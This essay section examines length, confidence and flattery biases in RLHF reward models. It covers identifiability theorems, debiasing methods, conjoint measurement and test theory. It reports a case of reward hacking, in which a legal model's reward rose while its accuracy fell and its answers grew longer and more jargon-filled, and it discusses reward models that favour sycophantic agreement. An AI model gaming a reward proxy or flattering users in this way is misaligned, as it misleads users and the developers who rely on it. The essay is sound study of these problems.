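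To rule out the absurd explanations, we need what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, an assumption about the reward function or the planner that observation alone can't supply. People rely on such assumptions all the time when they judge one another. In one example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. Alice may want the money and believe, from the odds, that Bob's cards are weaker. Or Alice may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, from Bob's confident play, that Bob's cards are stronger. The two goals are opposites, but both lead Alice to call.

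In real life we would find out by watching what Alice does when Alice knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we already make a huge number of normative assumptions when we interpret such evidence. They also consider examining how Alice decides, since calculating the odds would suggest that Alice wants the money. But this works only if we know which parts of Alice's brain represent the odds and which represent Bob's confidence.

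### From behaviour to ratings

A rating is easier to interpret than a call at poker because the rater has been asked which answer is better, and we normally assume that they are trying to answer that question. This is also a normative assumption, but a modest one. It rules out raters who have no preferences or who deliberately pick what they hate.

Stronger assumptions about raters allow stronger conclusions. Skalse and colleagues studied idealised decision problems in which a rater compares sequences of actions. If the rater's choices exactly follow a Bradley–Terry-type formula, unlimited comparisons of every kind determine the reward function almost completely. The rater's mistakes help because how often the rater picks the worse option shows how much better the other one is. A rater who never made mistakes would reveal only which option is better. Skalse and colleagues stress that the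 result relies heavily on the precise pattern of the mistakes.

Their theorem doesn't show that the true reward can be recovered despite length bias, because a bonus for length is not the kind of random mistake they assume. If raters choose according to quality plus a bonus for length, their comparisons determine the sum of the two, so the recovered reward still includes the bonus.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore also applies to ratings, with a rater's habits of judgement in place of the planner. For any true reward, some set of habits would produce the observed choices. The additive assumption restricts those habits to a bonus for length, so answers of equal length keep their true order, but it doesn't determine the size of the bonus. Huang and colleagues set the size by making a normative assumption that long and short answers are equally good on average.

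A second source of data may help separate quality from bias. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Armstrong and Mindermann's AI learns the reward function and the planner at the same time, from a single stream of data. A developer could instead use maths questions with known answers to measure how much raters overvalue length, then correct the same raters' verdicts on poems. This assumes that length misleads people equally in maths and in poetry, which ratings of poems can't test.

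It is also hard to know how much an error in such an assumption would distort the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a mistaken model of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, although the errors shrank as the model became more accurate. They also mention an attempt to learn people's habits and rewards in separate steps, which ran into serious practical difficulties.

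### Can differences between raters reveal the bias?

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) reach a more optimistic result in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They treat the text of an answer as the product of hidden factors, which might include its accuracy, tone and wordiness, and they call some of these factors spurious. They prove that, under certain conditions, the non-spurious factors are identifiable as a group. This means the data are enough to separate the group from the spurious factors, though they may not be enough to separate accuracy from clarity within it. A reward model trained only on the non-spurious factors would then be free of the bias.

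One of the two theorems applies when researchers can measure a feature connected with the bias, such as length. Any pattern involving the spurious factors must become more or less common as length changes, and comparing two lengths can be enough. The theorem then guarantees that the factors statistically independent of length are identifiable.

But Ng and colleagues define a factor as spurious if it depends on the chosen feature, rather than discovering that it is spurious. If longer answers in a dataset tend to be more thorough, thoroughness is spurious by this definition, and the useful content that was worth 0.5 to answers of A's length is removed along with the padding. In the method they base on the theorem, a neural network first learns to separate the factors using only the answers and the measured feature, without the raters' choices. They then use the preference data to fit a reward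 to the factors that remain.

Their experiments show that the method can work once someone has named the feature. One used questions in which the user suggests an answer. The researchers added "Yes, you are right" to 80% of the correct answers given to users who had guessed correctly, and to 20% of the wrong answers given to users who had guessed wrongly, so agreement predicted correctness in the training data. They then varied the strength of this link in the test data. Their reward model's accuracy never fell below 63%, while an ordinary reward model fell to 47% and the method of Wang and colleagues to 54%. The added sentence was indisputably spurious, because the researchers had put it there themselves.

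The other theorem requires no measured feature and relies on differences between raters. It assumes each rater's score is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors, and different raters respond to different factors. If the answers and the weights vary enough, the factors that all the raters share are identifiable. In an example from the paper, one rater responds to factors 1 to 4 and another to factors 3 to 5, so factors 3 and 4 are identifiable as a pair.

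We can equate the shared factors with the non-spurious ones only if every rater also responds to every non-spurious factor and no spurious factor influences all the raters. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that if everyone responded to a spurious factor, nothing would distinguish it from a non-spurious one.

This excludes the biases that people worry about most. If a confident tone sways every rater, it is a shared factor, and the method keeps it as part of quality. A factor counts as shared if every rater responds to it, however strongly and in whichever direction. Length is therefore shared even if one rater loves long answers and another can't stand them. But if one rater in a hundred doesn't respond to humour, humour isn't shared, and the method discards it. The theorem does identify something real, which is what the raters have in common, but whether that is the same as quality depends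 on conditions that the ratings can't confirm. Ng and colleagues ran no experiments on this version.

Simpler mathematics leads to a similar conclusion. *BA-DPO* (2026) proposes a way to train a language model directly on preferences while accounting for each rater's bias. It splits that bias into the group's average bias and the rater's deviation from it. If three raters give long answers bonuses of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the average is 0.6 and the deviations are −0.3, 0 and +0.3. The average bonus depends only on the prompt and the answer, so it can be included in a reward function without changing any prediction. The deviations also depend on the rater, so no single reward function can reproduce them.

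These three raters differ, so at least two of them must depart from any common standard, but we can't tell from their differences what that standard is. The correct bonus could be 0.3, with two raters overvaluing length, or 0.9, with two undervaluing it, or zero, with all three overvaluing it.

### What randomised rewriting can establish

Researchers can have a language model pad a randomly chosen subset of answers, rather than rely on answers that happen to be long or short. The padding then has no systematic connection with the topic, the correctness of the answer or the person who rates it.

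In ordinary preference data, hidden factors often affect both the answers people see and how they rate them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the people who rate answers have often written the prompts themselves. Medical experts, for example, ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon, and may also like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to favour jargon for everyone. An observed link between a feature and people's choices reflects a cause only if there are no such hidden factors and the relevant combinations of features have some chance of occurring. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend that researchers deliberately alter answers. Assigning the changes at random prevents hidden factors from influencing which version a rater sees, and rewriting can produce combinations that rarely occur naturally,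 such as a long answer with little content.

An experiment of this kind can separate the effect of padding from other differences between long and short answers, which averaging scores can't do. Suppose that padding answers from 800 to 2,000 characters raises a reward model's score by 0.4 on average. Then padding accounts for 0.4 of the 0.9 gap, and the other differences account for the remaining 0.5. Subtracting only the 0.4 gives a corrected margin of +0.2, so A wins.

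The experiment has only separated the effect of padding (0.4) from the effect of everything else (0.5), so we can't assume that the first is bias and the second is quality. The other differences may include flattery or a more confident tone. Some of the padding may also be useful, for instance if it repeats a difficult point for a beginner who missed it the first time. Lamparth and colleagues define a spurious feature in terms of its effect on the true reward, whereas a rewriting experiment measures a feature's effect on a score or a choice.

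The experiment is more informative if researchers repeat it with human raters. If padding adds 0.4 to the model's margin but only 0.1 to the margin implied by the raters' choices, the model exaggerates the raters' preference for length and is biased relative to their choices. If padding adds 0.4 to both margins, the model has learned the raters' preference correctly, but the experiment doesn't show whether that preference is mistaken.

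The size of the effect also depends on how an answer is lengthened, because repetition, extra examples and polite phrases may affect readers quite differently. Researchers therefore measure the effect of a particular kind of added text rather than of length alone. They can test several kinds, but they still have to decide which count as padding.

Experiments can also target the users. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines whether a user's bias can be identified from behaviour at all. It adapts reward poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the rewards a learning system receives, to actively probe what users prefer.

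Such probing can rule out many theories about how a person responds to feedback, but any reward function would still fit the results. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that an AI has complete information about what the person would do in every situation, including every possible experiment.

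## Is the bias separable from quality at all?

Subtracting a length-bias term depends on two assumptions that people often treat as one. The first is that content and length contribute separately to a score, so extra length adds the same amount whatever the answer says. The second is that this amount is unrelated to quality, so subtracting it loses nothing of value. Either could be true without the other. For example, length might add 0.9 to the score of every long answer because readers value fuller explanations. The effects would then be additive, but subtracting the 0.9 would remove something worth keeping.

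We can always split a score into bias and quality, so additivity is testable only if we specify what must stay fixed as length changes. The natural candidate is content. If two answers make the same points at different lengths, they should have the same true reward, and length should account for the whole difference between their scores.

### Testing whether two effects add up

Physicists can check that lengths add up by laying rods end to end, but nobody can do that with two amounts of liking. For this reason, a committee of British scientists concluded in 1940 that psychological attributes could not be measured scientifically. In *Simultaneous conjoint measurement* (1964), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey presented a method that does not require physically adding amounts. Additive conjoint measurement combines every level of one factor with every level of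 another and uses only the ranking of the combinations. If the ranking meets certain conditions, we can give each level a number so that the sum for each combination reproduces the ranking.

To test the additive assumption, we would write several pieces of content, each at several lengths, and rank the results. If the assumption holds and content A beats content B at one length, A must beat B at every length, because both get the same length bonus and it cancels out. Similarly, if the long version beats the short version for one piece of content, it must do so for every piece.

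This condition fails easily. Suppose that raters' choices imply the following scores for a question with a one-fact answer, such as the capital of Peru, and for a request for a tutorial:

| Prompt | Short answer | Long answer | Gain from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact question | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Request for a tutorial | 0.5 | 2.4 | +1.9 |

Scores for different prompts aren't comparable, but here we only need to compare the two answers to each prompt. A length bonus shared by both prompts would have to be negative to explain the scores for the one-fact question and positive to explain those for the tutorial. A more flexible length curve, like the one Zhao and colleagues fit, doesn't help, because it still gives both long answers the same bonus if they are the same length.

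With three contents and three lengths, the ranking must also satisfy a condition called double cancellation. Here are hypothetical scores for nine answers to the same tutorial request:

| Content | 50 words | 200 words | 800 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Partial | 4 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Bare | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Complete content beats partial content at every length, partial beats bare, and extra words always help, so the table passes the simpler test. But the complete answer at 200 words beats the partial one at 800 (8 to 7), and the partial answer at 50 words beats the bare one at 200 (4 to 3). If q is the contribution of content and b that of length, then

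q(complete) + b(200) > q(partial) + b(800)

q(partial) + b(50) > q(bare) + b(200)

Adding the two lines and cancelling what appears on both sides gives

q(complete) + b(50) > q(bare) + b(800)

So the complete answer at 50 words should beat the bare one at 800. But it loses 5 to 6, perhaps because a whole tutorial squeezed into 50 words is too dense to follow. No values of q and b can reproduce this ranking.

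Real raters are inconsistent, so a few odd choices could break these conditions by accident. Researchers have since developed statistical versions of the tests. A bigger obstacle is that ordinary preference data rarely contain the same content at several lengths. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs of answers designed to separate content quality from wordiness, which is close to the data the tests need.

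### Additive on which scale?

Luce and Tukey used only rankings because whether an effect is additive can depend on how we number the outcomes. If length doubles every score, its effect isn't additive, but it adds the same amount to the logarithm of each score.

Psychologists ran into this problem with ratings of people. Birnbaum (1974), in *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions*, had people rate how likeable someone described by two adjectives would be. The more likeable one adjective was, the more difference the other made, so the effects weren't additive. Stretching some parts of the rating scale more than others could remove this discrepancy. Birnbaum therefore ran four experiments to develop ways of telling whether people really combined the adjectives non-additively or just used the rating scale unevenly.

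Percentages cause the same problem. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* warns that interactions between factors can appear or disappear with the choice of scale, for example when the scale has a floor and a ceiling. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a length bonus of 0.9 raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 71%, or from 95% to 98%. The same bonus to the reward model's score adds 21 percentage points in one case and 3 in the other. "The bias is additive" is therefore a claim about the score before the formula converts it to a probability. If raters' choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the effects of bias and quality might add up on some other scale or on none.

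However, changing the scale can't remove the interaction in the example of the one-fact question and the tutorial, because a rescaling that preserves order can't turn a loss into a win. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues state the rule that rescaling can remove any interaction except one that crosses over. This rule works for two-by-two tables, but a larger table can have an interaction that no rescaling removes even without a crossover, as the nine tutorial answers do.

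Some researchers have partly given up on addition. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, correct process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. They compute

corrected score = s × (r − c) − α × length

Here r is the original score, s is a number between 0 and 1 that a second network produces from wordiness and similar features, and c and α are constants the developer picks. Because s multiplies r, two steps of the same length and style can lose different amounts if their original scores differ.

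### A separate length effect for each prompt

The obvious repair is to let the value of length depend on the prompt. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, do this with a reward model that, like *ODIN*, has one head for quality and one for length. They add a third head that reads the prompt and decides how much length should count:

reward = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score

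*ODIN* discards the length score before training a chatbot, whereas Bu and colleagues keep it, because they think raters can have good reasons to prefer a longer answer. For example, they expect users to want more detail when a prompt says "Explain to me like I'm five", but they think a question about what gives garlic and other non-pepper foods their spice calls for a short answer.

This flexibility makes additivity much easier to satisfy. A length effect of −0.8 for the one-fact question and +1.9 for the tutorial fits the first table perfectly, but the model could fit any scores in that table, because it has two adjustable values per prompt and the table has only two scores per prompt. Only scores for several contents under the same prompt could show that the model is wrong, and the scores for the nine tutorial answers do.

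With a different length curve for every prompt, a developer also has to decide how much of the curve is bias for each kind of prompt, instead of just once, or rely on a network trained to copy the raters. When raters mark down a long answer to the one-fact question, they may be right that the padding wastes their time, or they may be unfairly impatient with useful context.

### Does the length effect have any value?

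Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, also assume that effects add up, but they argue that the effect of length has some value. They model the quality a judge sees in an answer as the sum of two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity, and by definition doesn't depend on length. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer. They estimate it with a measure of entropy, and it usually grows with length.

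They tested this on AlpacaEval, with a GPT-4 model from late 2023 as both the baseline chatbot and the judge. The model is now old, but the experiments separate length from information, which most preference data mix together. In one, they pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information. The repeated answer won less than half of its comparisons with the original. In another, they asked GPT-4 for detailed or concise answers, and the detailed ones beat its normal answers 65.8% of the time, while the concise ones did so 16.0% of the time. The judge seemed to reward the information that usually comes with length, and it marked down long answers full of unrelated details.

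A text pasted three times looks like a malfunction, though, so a judge could reject it and still overrate subtler padding. Other models reward even repetition. Zheng and colleagues lengthened steps in mathematical solutions without changing the logic, either by duplicating text or by having a language model rewrite it more wordily, and process reward models consistently scored the longer steps higher. Whether length itself raises the score therefore depends on the model.

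Hu and colleagues also asked 25 people to compare the answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that GPT-4's answers won under each of three instructions. GPT-4 wrote the "Enhanced" answers under an instruction to be detailed, relevant and logical.

| Type of answer | People | AI judge | AI judge after length control | People, with references of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
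| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

For concise answers, the judge's raw verdict differed from people's by about 5 points, and its length-controlled verdict differed by 24. Hu and colleagues conclude that length control is unreliable because length affects what people prefer. They are right if the aim is to predict which answers people will choose.

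But length control is meant to estimate how often the answers would win if both sides were equally long, and the last column of the table is a better check on that. The team had GPT-4 write new reference answers in five length bands of 200 words each, then compared each answer with a reference from its own band. The concise answers won 29.6% of the time with human judges, which is much closer to the length-controlled 35.2% than to 10.8%. On this evidence, length control did roughly what it was supposed to do for GPT-4, although its estimate for the enhanced answers was 9.5 points too low.

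Length control did much worse for concise answers from two other chatbots. When people judged, Llama 3's answers won 5.7% of the time against the normal references and 7.2% against references of similar length. For Qwen 1.5, the figures were 9.2% and 8.6%. Matching the lengths hardly changed the win rates, so shortness wasn't the reason these answers lost. Length control nevertheless raised their win rates to 25.7% and 31.0%, correcting for a disadvantage that doesn't appear in people's choices.

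The human results come from 25 technology professionals and researchers with expertise in language models. Their preference for detail doesn't show that the detail was good for anyone, and other readers may have less patience for it. In one example from the study, a prompt about whether a tweet is offensive, the AI judge chose a rambling answer with hundreds of words of reasoning, while people chose a much shorter one.

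Even desirability and information mass are less cleanly separated than their definitions suggest. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers in the five length bands, the win rate rose from 20.7% at an average of 146 words to 71.2% at 708, then fell to 67.0% at 913. They explain the fall by saying that very long answers lose desirability, for instance by becoming less consistent. That is plausible, but it means that desirability depends on length.

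### Padding, confidence and flattery in five reward models

Grade-school maths offers a cleaner test, because padding a correct answer doesn't make it wrong. Fein and colleagues measured how often reward models preferred a correct solution, concise or padded, to a wrong one, before and after removing the padding direction. The table shows their results.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Padded, before | Concise, after | Padded, after |
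|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen, 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI Llama, 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, scores 84% on padded solutions but no better than chance on concise ones, because it was picking the longer answer. Removing the direction lowered its accuracy on padded solutions by 37 points without reducing its mathematical ability, so the removed part was worthless in this model.

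The four newer models penalise padding. Among them, the AllenAI model lost the most accuracy to it (25 points), and removing the direction recovered most of that loss. Yet on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, all four tended to give longer answers higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Part of this may reflect differences between prompts, or longer answers that deserved their scores. But a developer who saw only this correlation would subtract points from long answers and so increase the penalty on padded maths solutions.

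Fein and colleagues saw something similar when they tested Huang and colleagues' correction, which subtracts the average score at each length. They had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction worked well by its own standard, cutting the average size of the correlation between length and reward across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to a single prompt, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Removing a padding direction built from AlpacaEval answers reduced this within-prompt average to 0.04.

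On maths questions, the newer models had almost no length bias among answers to the same question, but the correction by Huang and colleagues introduced a bias towards long answers, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.15. The average accuracy of the five models' choices fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, whereas removing the padding direction raised it to 62.8%. The correction probably introduced this bias because hard questions get long solutions that score badly. Averaged over all questions, this looks like a bias against length, so the correction favours long solutions to every question.

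A second experiment tested whether confidence carries useful information. The researchers labelled the correct answer to each question with low, medium or high confidence and noted which label a reward model scored highest. They then measured how well the model's preference for higher confidence correlated with ranking the correct answer first, before and after removing the directions for the three labels. For the larger Skywork Qwen model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For the Skywork Llama model, which had been the best of the five, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13. For the AllenAI model, it rose from 0.27 to 0.33 when they removed half of the component, but fell to 0.10 when they removed all of it. In the Llama and AllenAI models, which were better calibrated to begin with, the preference for a confident label seems partly to have reflected whether the model could pick out the right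 answer.

Agreement with the user is even harder to separate from quality. Agreeing is good only when the user is right, so no fixed bonus or penalty for agreement can be correct in every case. Length has the same problem, since it helps in a tutorial but not in the answer to a one-fact question. Fein and colleagues removed a direction for agreement from the larger Skywork Qwen model. On one benchmark, the share of questions on which a user's wrong suggestion misled the model fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. But among questions the model got wrong by itself, correct suggestions helped on 57.0% before the removal and 16.8% after. In the AllenAI model, on maths questions, the share helped fell from 96.3% to 27.6%, and the share misled rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

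To see why, the researchers trained linear classifiers on the reward models' activations. In four of the five models, a classifier could tell padded answers from concise ones almost perfectly, and in most of them it did little better than chance after the researchers removed a single direction. Even before this removal, classifiers could barely tell agreement with a mistaken user from agreement with a correct one, scoring between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a reward model hardly distinguishes flattery from justified agreement, removing a direction is unlikely to remove only the flattery.

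They also found that reward models favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. The researchers expect this bias to be hard to remove with simple methods too, because style is mixed up with content.

### Correcting too much

Overcorrection means removing so much of a feature's influence that the reward model gets worse, for example by preferring answers that are too short. Bu and colleagues looked for it by training reward models on about 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. They split the comparisons by whether raters had chosen the shorter or the longer answer.

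An ordinary reward model disagreed with the raters in 64% of the cases where they chose the shorter answer and in 19% of the cases where they chose the longer one. With *ODIN*, these error rates were 39% and 45%, and overall accuracy dropped from 62.2% to 57.9%. The model whose length effect varied with the prompt had error rates of 47% and 30% and an overall accuracy of 63.2%.

These figures are weaker evidence of overcorrection than they seem. Bu and colleagues call a comparison "length-sensitive" whenever raters chose the longer answer, but the raters may have chosen it because it was more accurate or because they mistook length for quality. Any method that relies less on length will tend to lose accuracy on those comparisons. If the raters overvalue length, a debiased model should also disagree with them more often than a biased one. The drop from 62.2% to 57.9% means that *ODIN* agrees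 with the raters less often, which is a fault only if the raters chose correctly.

The team also trained chatbots with these reward models and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of a chatbot trained on the ordinary reward model. The *ODIN* chatbot won 28% of the comparisons and lost 31%, while the one trained with the prompt-dependent model won 37% and lost 28%. This supports letting the effect of length vary by prompt, although an AI judge may also have a length bias. The gain in reward-model accuracy did not hold when the team started from two other language models. With those, the ordinary reward model was slightly more accurate than the prompt-dependent one.

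Results in mathematics are easier to interpret because correctness doesn't depend on a rater's taste. Zheng and colleagues had a process reward model choose the best of 16 solutions to each problem, with solutions from three language models on two benchmarks. Correcting the rewards with a local regression on length, like the one Huang and colleagues use, lowered accuracy in all six tests, by 1.4 to 8.4 points. The prompt-dependent method by Bu and colleagues lowered it in five. Very short steps often leave out necessary reasoning, so some of the link between length and reward here reflects quality, and corrections that treat it as bias can remove useful information.

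### When a rough correction is good enough

Defenders of the additive assumption can reply that it doesn't have to be exactly true. Engineers often use linear approximations to curved relationships, and Fein and colleagues present their method as a first-order correction that can be useful without fully resolving a bias.

This reply works when the correction reduces the error in the margin. Suppose length gives one answer an undeserved lead of β over another, and the correction subtracts s. The error changes from β to |β − s|, which is smaller when s is between 0 and 2β. In the running example, the correction subtracts 0.9, so it helps if the undeserved part of the lead is more than 0.45. If the undeserved part is only 0.4, the correction increases the error slightly, from 0.4 to 0.5.

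The correction can also help when the bias varies between prompts. If the undeserved leads on three prompts are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, subtracting the average of 0.6 leaves errors of size 0.4, 0 and 0.4. The average squared error falls from 0.47 to 0.11, even though the error on one prompt doubles. Subtracting the true average bias never increases the average squared error, however much the bias varies.

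This only works, however, if the average the developer subtracts reflects only the bias and no useful content. The average also has to come from prompts like those the reward model will be used on. If the reward model overvalues length on some prompts and undervalues it on others, the average may be close to zero, and subtracting it will correct almost nothing.

The experiments fit this pattern fairly well. DeBERTa had a strong and consistent preference for long maths solutions, and removing the padding direction raised the accuracy of its choices among 64 answers from 32.8% to 36.4%. The four newer models had almost no such preference when choosing among solutions to the same question, and their accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. A light correction can also be useful without improving accuracy. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, a small fixed penalty on length changed accuracy by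 at most 0.6 points and shortened the chosen solutions by 3% to 19%.

A rough correction for bias is safer on a leaderboard than in a reward model. A leaderboard averages over hundreds of prompts, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A reward model is used to compare answers to the same prompt, so overrating a rambling answer about the capital of Peru doesn't offset underrating a good tutorial.

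## What would the true reward be if it existed independently of the ratings?

Correcting for length helps if it removes an advantage that an answer didn't deserve. A realist thinks that what an answer deserves is a fact that would hold even if nobody had ever rated the answer. This fact could be whether the answer is correct, which anyone can check. It could be a preference that the rater already holds and that causes the rating. Or it could be how good the answer is, regardless of what anyone prefers.

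### Answers that someone can check

17 × 23 is 391 regardless of what a rater thinks. A rater who picks a confident "381" is wrong, and a reward model that learns to agree with the rater learns the same error.

The same holds in any field where questions have known answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a language model through training on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, its reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that its earlier version had got right, and the reverse happened on only 4. Its answers were also 86 words longer on average, with more citations and more legalese. The reward had missed whether the answers were correct, which the researchers could check independently.

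Correctness is only part of quality. It divides answers into right and wrong, so all the right ones tie. If a reward model scores a wrong solution above a padded correct one, we can tell from correctness alone that it has erred. But we can't use correctness to decide whether a concise solution should score higher than a padded one when both are right, or by how much.

Adding more checkable facts helps only a little. We can test whether a program works, time it and count its lines, but to combine these measurements into one score, somebody has to decide how much extra speed justifies a hundred more lines of code. Testing the program can't settle that. This version of realism is also most convincing for tasks whose results can be checked directly, and developers need a reward model least for those tasks.

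### A preference that causes the rating

Neither of two poems about a goldfish can be right or wrong, but a realist can look for the true reward in the rater's preferences. Someone may have preferred dry humour to whimsy for years, and this preference may cause the rating, along with tiredness and haste. The true reward for that person would then be the strength of the preference. Whether raters hold such preferences before anyone asks is disputed. Even if they do, it isn't obvious that a constant leaning towards long answers would count as an error.

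Psychologists and statisticians have long dealt with this problem in mental testing. In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested treating the average mark that competent critics give an essay as its true mark, and each critic's departure from the average as an error. This became the basic equation of classical test theory:

X = T + E

In the equation X = T + E, X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. Brennan (2021), in *Measurement Models*, calls the equation deceptively simple, because nobody can observe T or E. It is of no use until T is defined.

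The standard definition of a true score comes from Lord and Novick's *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968). They imagine repeatedly asking a Mr Brown whether he favours the United Nations, wiping his memory of the question each time. His true score is his average response, so the errors in his individual responses average zero by definition.

Suppose we do the same to a rater who scores two answers out of ten. The rater thinks the content of answer A is worth 6 and the content of answer B 6.5. Out of habit, the rater also adds 1.5 for length to A, which is long, and 0.5 to B, which is shorter. Mood moves each score by up to a point. Five sessions, with the rater's memory wiped after each, might go like this:

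| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Answer B | 7.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 |

If further sessions give the same averages, the true scores are 7.5 and 7.0, so A is better. The errors for A are +1, −1, 0, −0.5 and +0.5, and they come only from mood. The length bonus is present in every session, so it is part of the true score. The online textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory* warns that a systematic influence that persists through the repetitions can become part of the true score, T, and that a highly reliable measure can still be biased. For example, a rater who scored answers only by character count would be perfectly reliable but biased toward length.

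To call the length bonus a bias, we need what test theorists call a platonic true score, which is the value of an attribute independent of any procedure for measuring it. The platonic scores here are 6 for A and 6.5 for B, so B is better, but we know them only because the example stipulated them. A rater who ignored length and thought A's content was worth 7.5 and B's 7.0 would produce the same table.

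The two kinds of true score can differ even for an unbiased rater. Preference data record choices, which can be coded as 1 for A and 0 for B. A rater who prefers A but is careless might choose it 80% of the time, which gives a classical true score of 0.8 and a platonic true score of 1. Relative to the platonic score, this rater's errors can only be negative, and the errors of a rater who prefers B can only be positive. The errors therefore depend on the platonic score, which classical test theory rules out.

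Joreskog, Linn and Werts (1971), in *A Congeneric Model for Platonic True Scores*, answered this difficulty with a model in which the true score is still yes or no but the errors average zero and are unrelated to it. For example, everyone could have a 0.2 chance of choosing A, with 0.6 added for those who prefer A. If A is the longer answer and raters lean towards length, the base chance might become 0.4 and the added amount 0.5. The errors would still average zero, so they would not reveal this bias.

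A bonus for length may also be part of a stable preference rather than a distortion of it, as it is for raters who enjoy long answers. Repeating the question can't distinguish these raters from those who mistake length for thoroughness, since both groups give the same average.

### Does a true score have to be real?

Researchers who estimate a hidden quantity usually write as though it exists. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden asked whether they have to. A latent variable is a quantity, such as intelligence, that a statistical model uses to explain observed scores but that nobody observes directly. They compare three readings of it:

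- **Realist:** the variable exists independently of the measurement.
- **Constructivist:** the variable is something researchers construct to organise their observations, and it need not exist apart from them.
- **Operationalist:** the variable is nothing more than the calculated score.

(Constructivism here concerns the researcher's variable. The constructivists who say that raters form their preferences while rating are making a different claim, about raters.)

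On the operationalist reading, the true reward is whatever the fitted model outputs, so a reward model can't be biased. Borsboom and colleagues write that, for an operationalist, each set of test questions measures a different variable. Likewise, two reward models trained on different comparisons would measure different things, so we couldn't use one to correct the other.

A constructivist asks only whether a model fits the observations, but models with different contents can fit equally well. Borsboom and colleagues describe two models that predict the same data, one with a single latent variable and the other with two correlated ones. A constructivist who equates "true" with "fits the data" has to treat the two as the same assumption. A developer who subtracts a length bonus, however, has to prefer the model that contains the bonus over one that fits equally well without it.

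Their main argument for realism is that we might be mistaken when we conclude from a test that John is more intelligent than Jane, which makes sense only if there is a truth about which of them is more intelligent. Likewise, someone who says that a reward model overrates answer A by 0.9 assumes that A has a correct score.

People who speak of estimation and error commit themselves to realism about the true reward, but realism could be false. Borsboom and colleagues claim only that it is the natural reading of the practice, and they stress that a good fit doesn't prove that a latent variable exists. They cite a demonstration that coin tosses, treated as answers to test questions, fit the Rasch model perfectly. Like Bradley–Terry, that model uses a sigmoid of a difference. If raters chose between answers by tossing coins, their choices would fit Bradley–Terry too, with every answer getting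 the same score.

A fitted variable may also describe a group without describing anyone in it. Borsboom and colleagues argue that we can learn little about the processes inside Einstein's head from a model of how people differ in intelligence. Similarly, if half the raters always choose A and the other half always choose B, a model fitted to the pooled data gives the two answers equal scores, although no rater is indifferent. So even if the model fits well, a realist needs separate evidence that each rater has a preference of the kind it describes.

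Quality might not be a cause of ratings at all. Psychologists usually suppose that a dominant personality makes people agree with statements such as "I would make a good military leader". Socioeconomic status, by contrast, summarises income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise changes it. If the quality of an answer is like dominance, there is something behind the ratings to discover. But quality may instead be a summary of accuracy, clarity and tone, in which case researchers have to choose how to weight them.

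Peterson's *Methodological empiricism* explains the popularity of realism among measurement theorists partly as a reaction against operationalism. That reaction is reasonable, but rejecting the view that the true reward is just the model's output doesn't tell us what the true reward is. Borsboom's *Latent variables* (2009) similarly argues that the true score in classical test theory is an operationalist concept, so the theory doesn't adequately represent the attribute a test is supposed to measure.

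For some purposes this doesn't matter. Skalse and Abate point out that it's fine for a program built to imitate someone to infer preferences the person doesn't have, as long as they help with the imitation. But a program meant to find out what the person wants has to get the preferences right. Debiasing has to get them right too, because its aim is to depart from what raters chose.

### Goodness that no preference settles

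On the strongest realist view, one answer can be better than another even if everyone would prefer the worse one. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people rated advice higher when it took their side, and that advice made them less willing to apologise. Suppose the raters learned about these effects and kept preferring the flattery because they didn't care about the person they had quarrelled with. Many of us would still call the advice bad, and this realist view would explain why.

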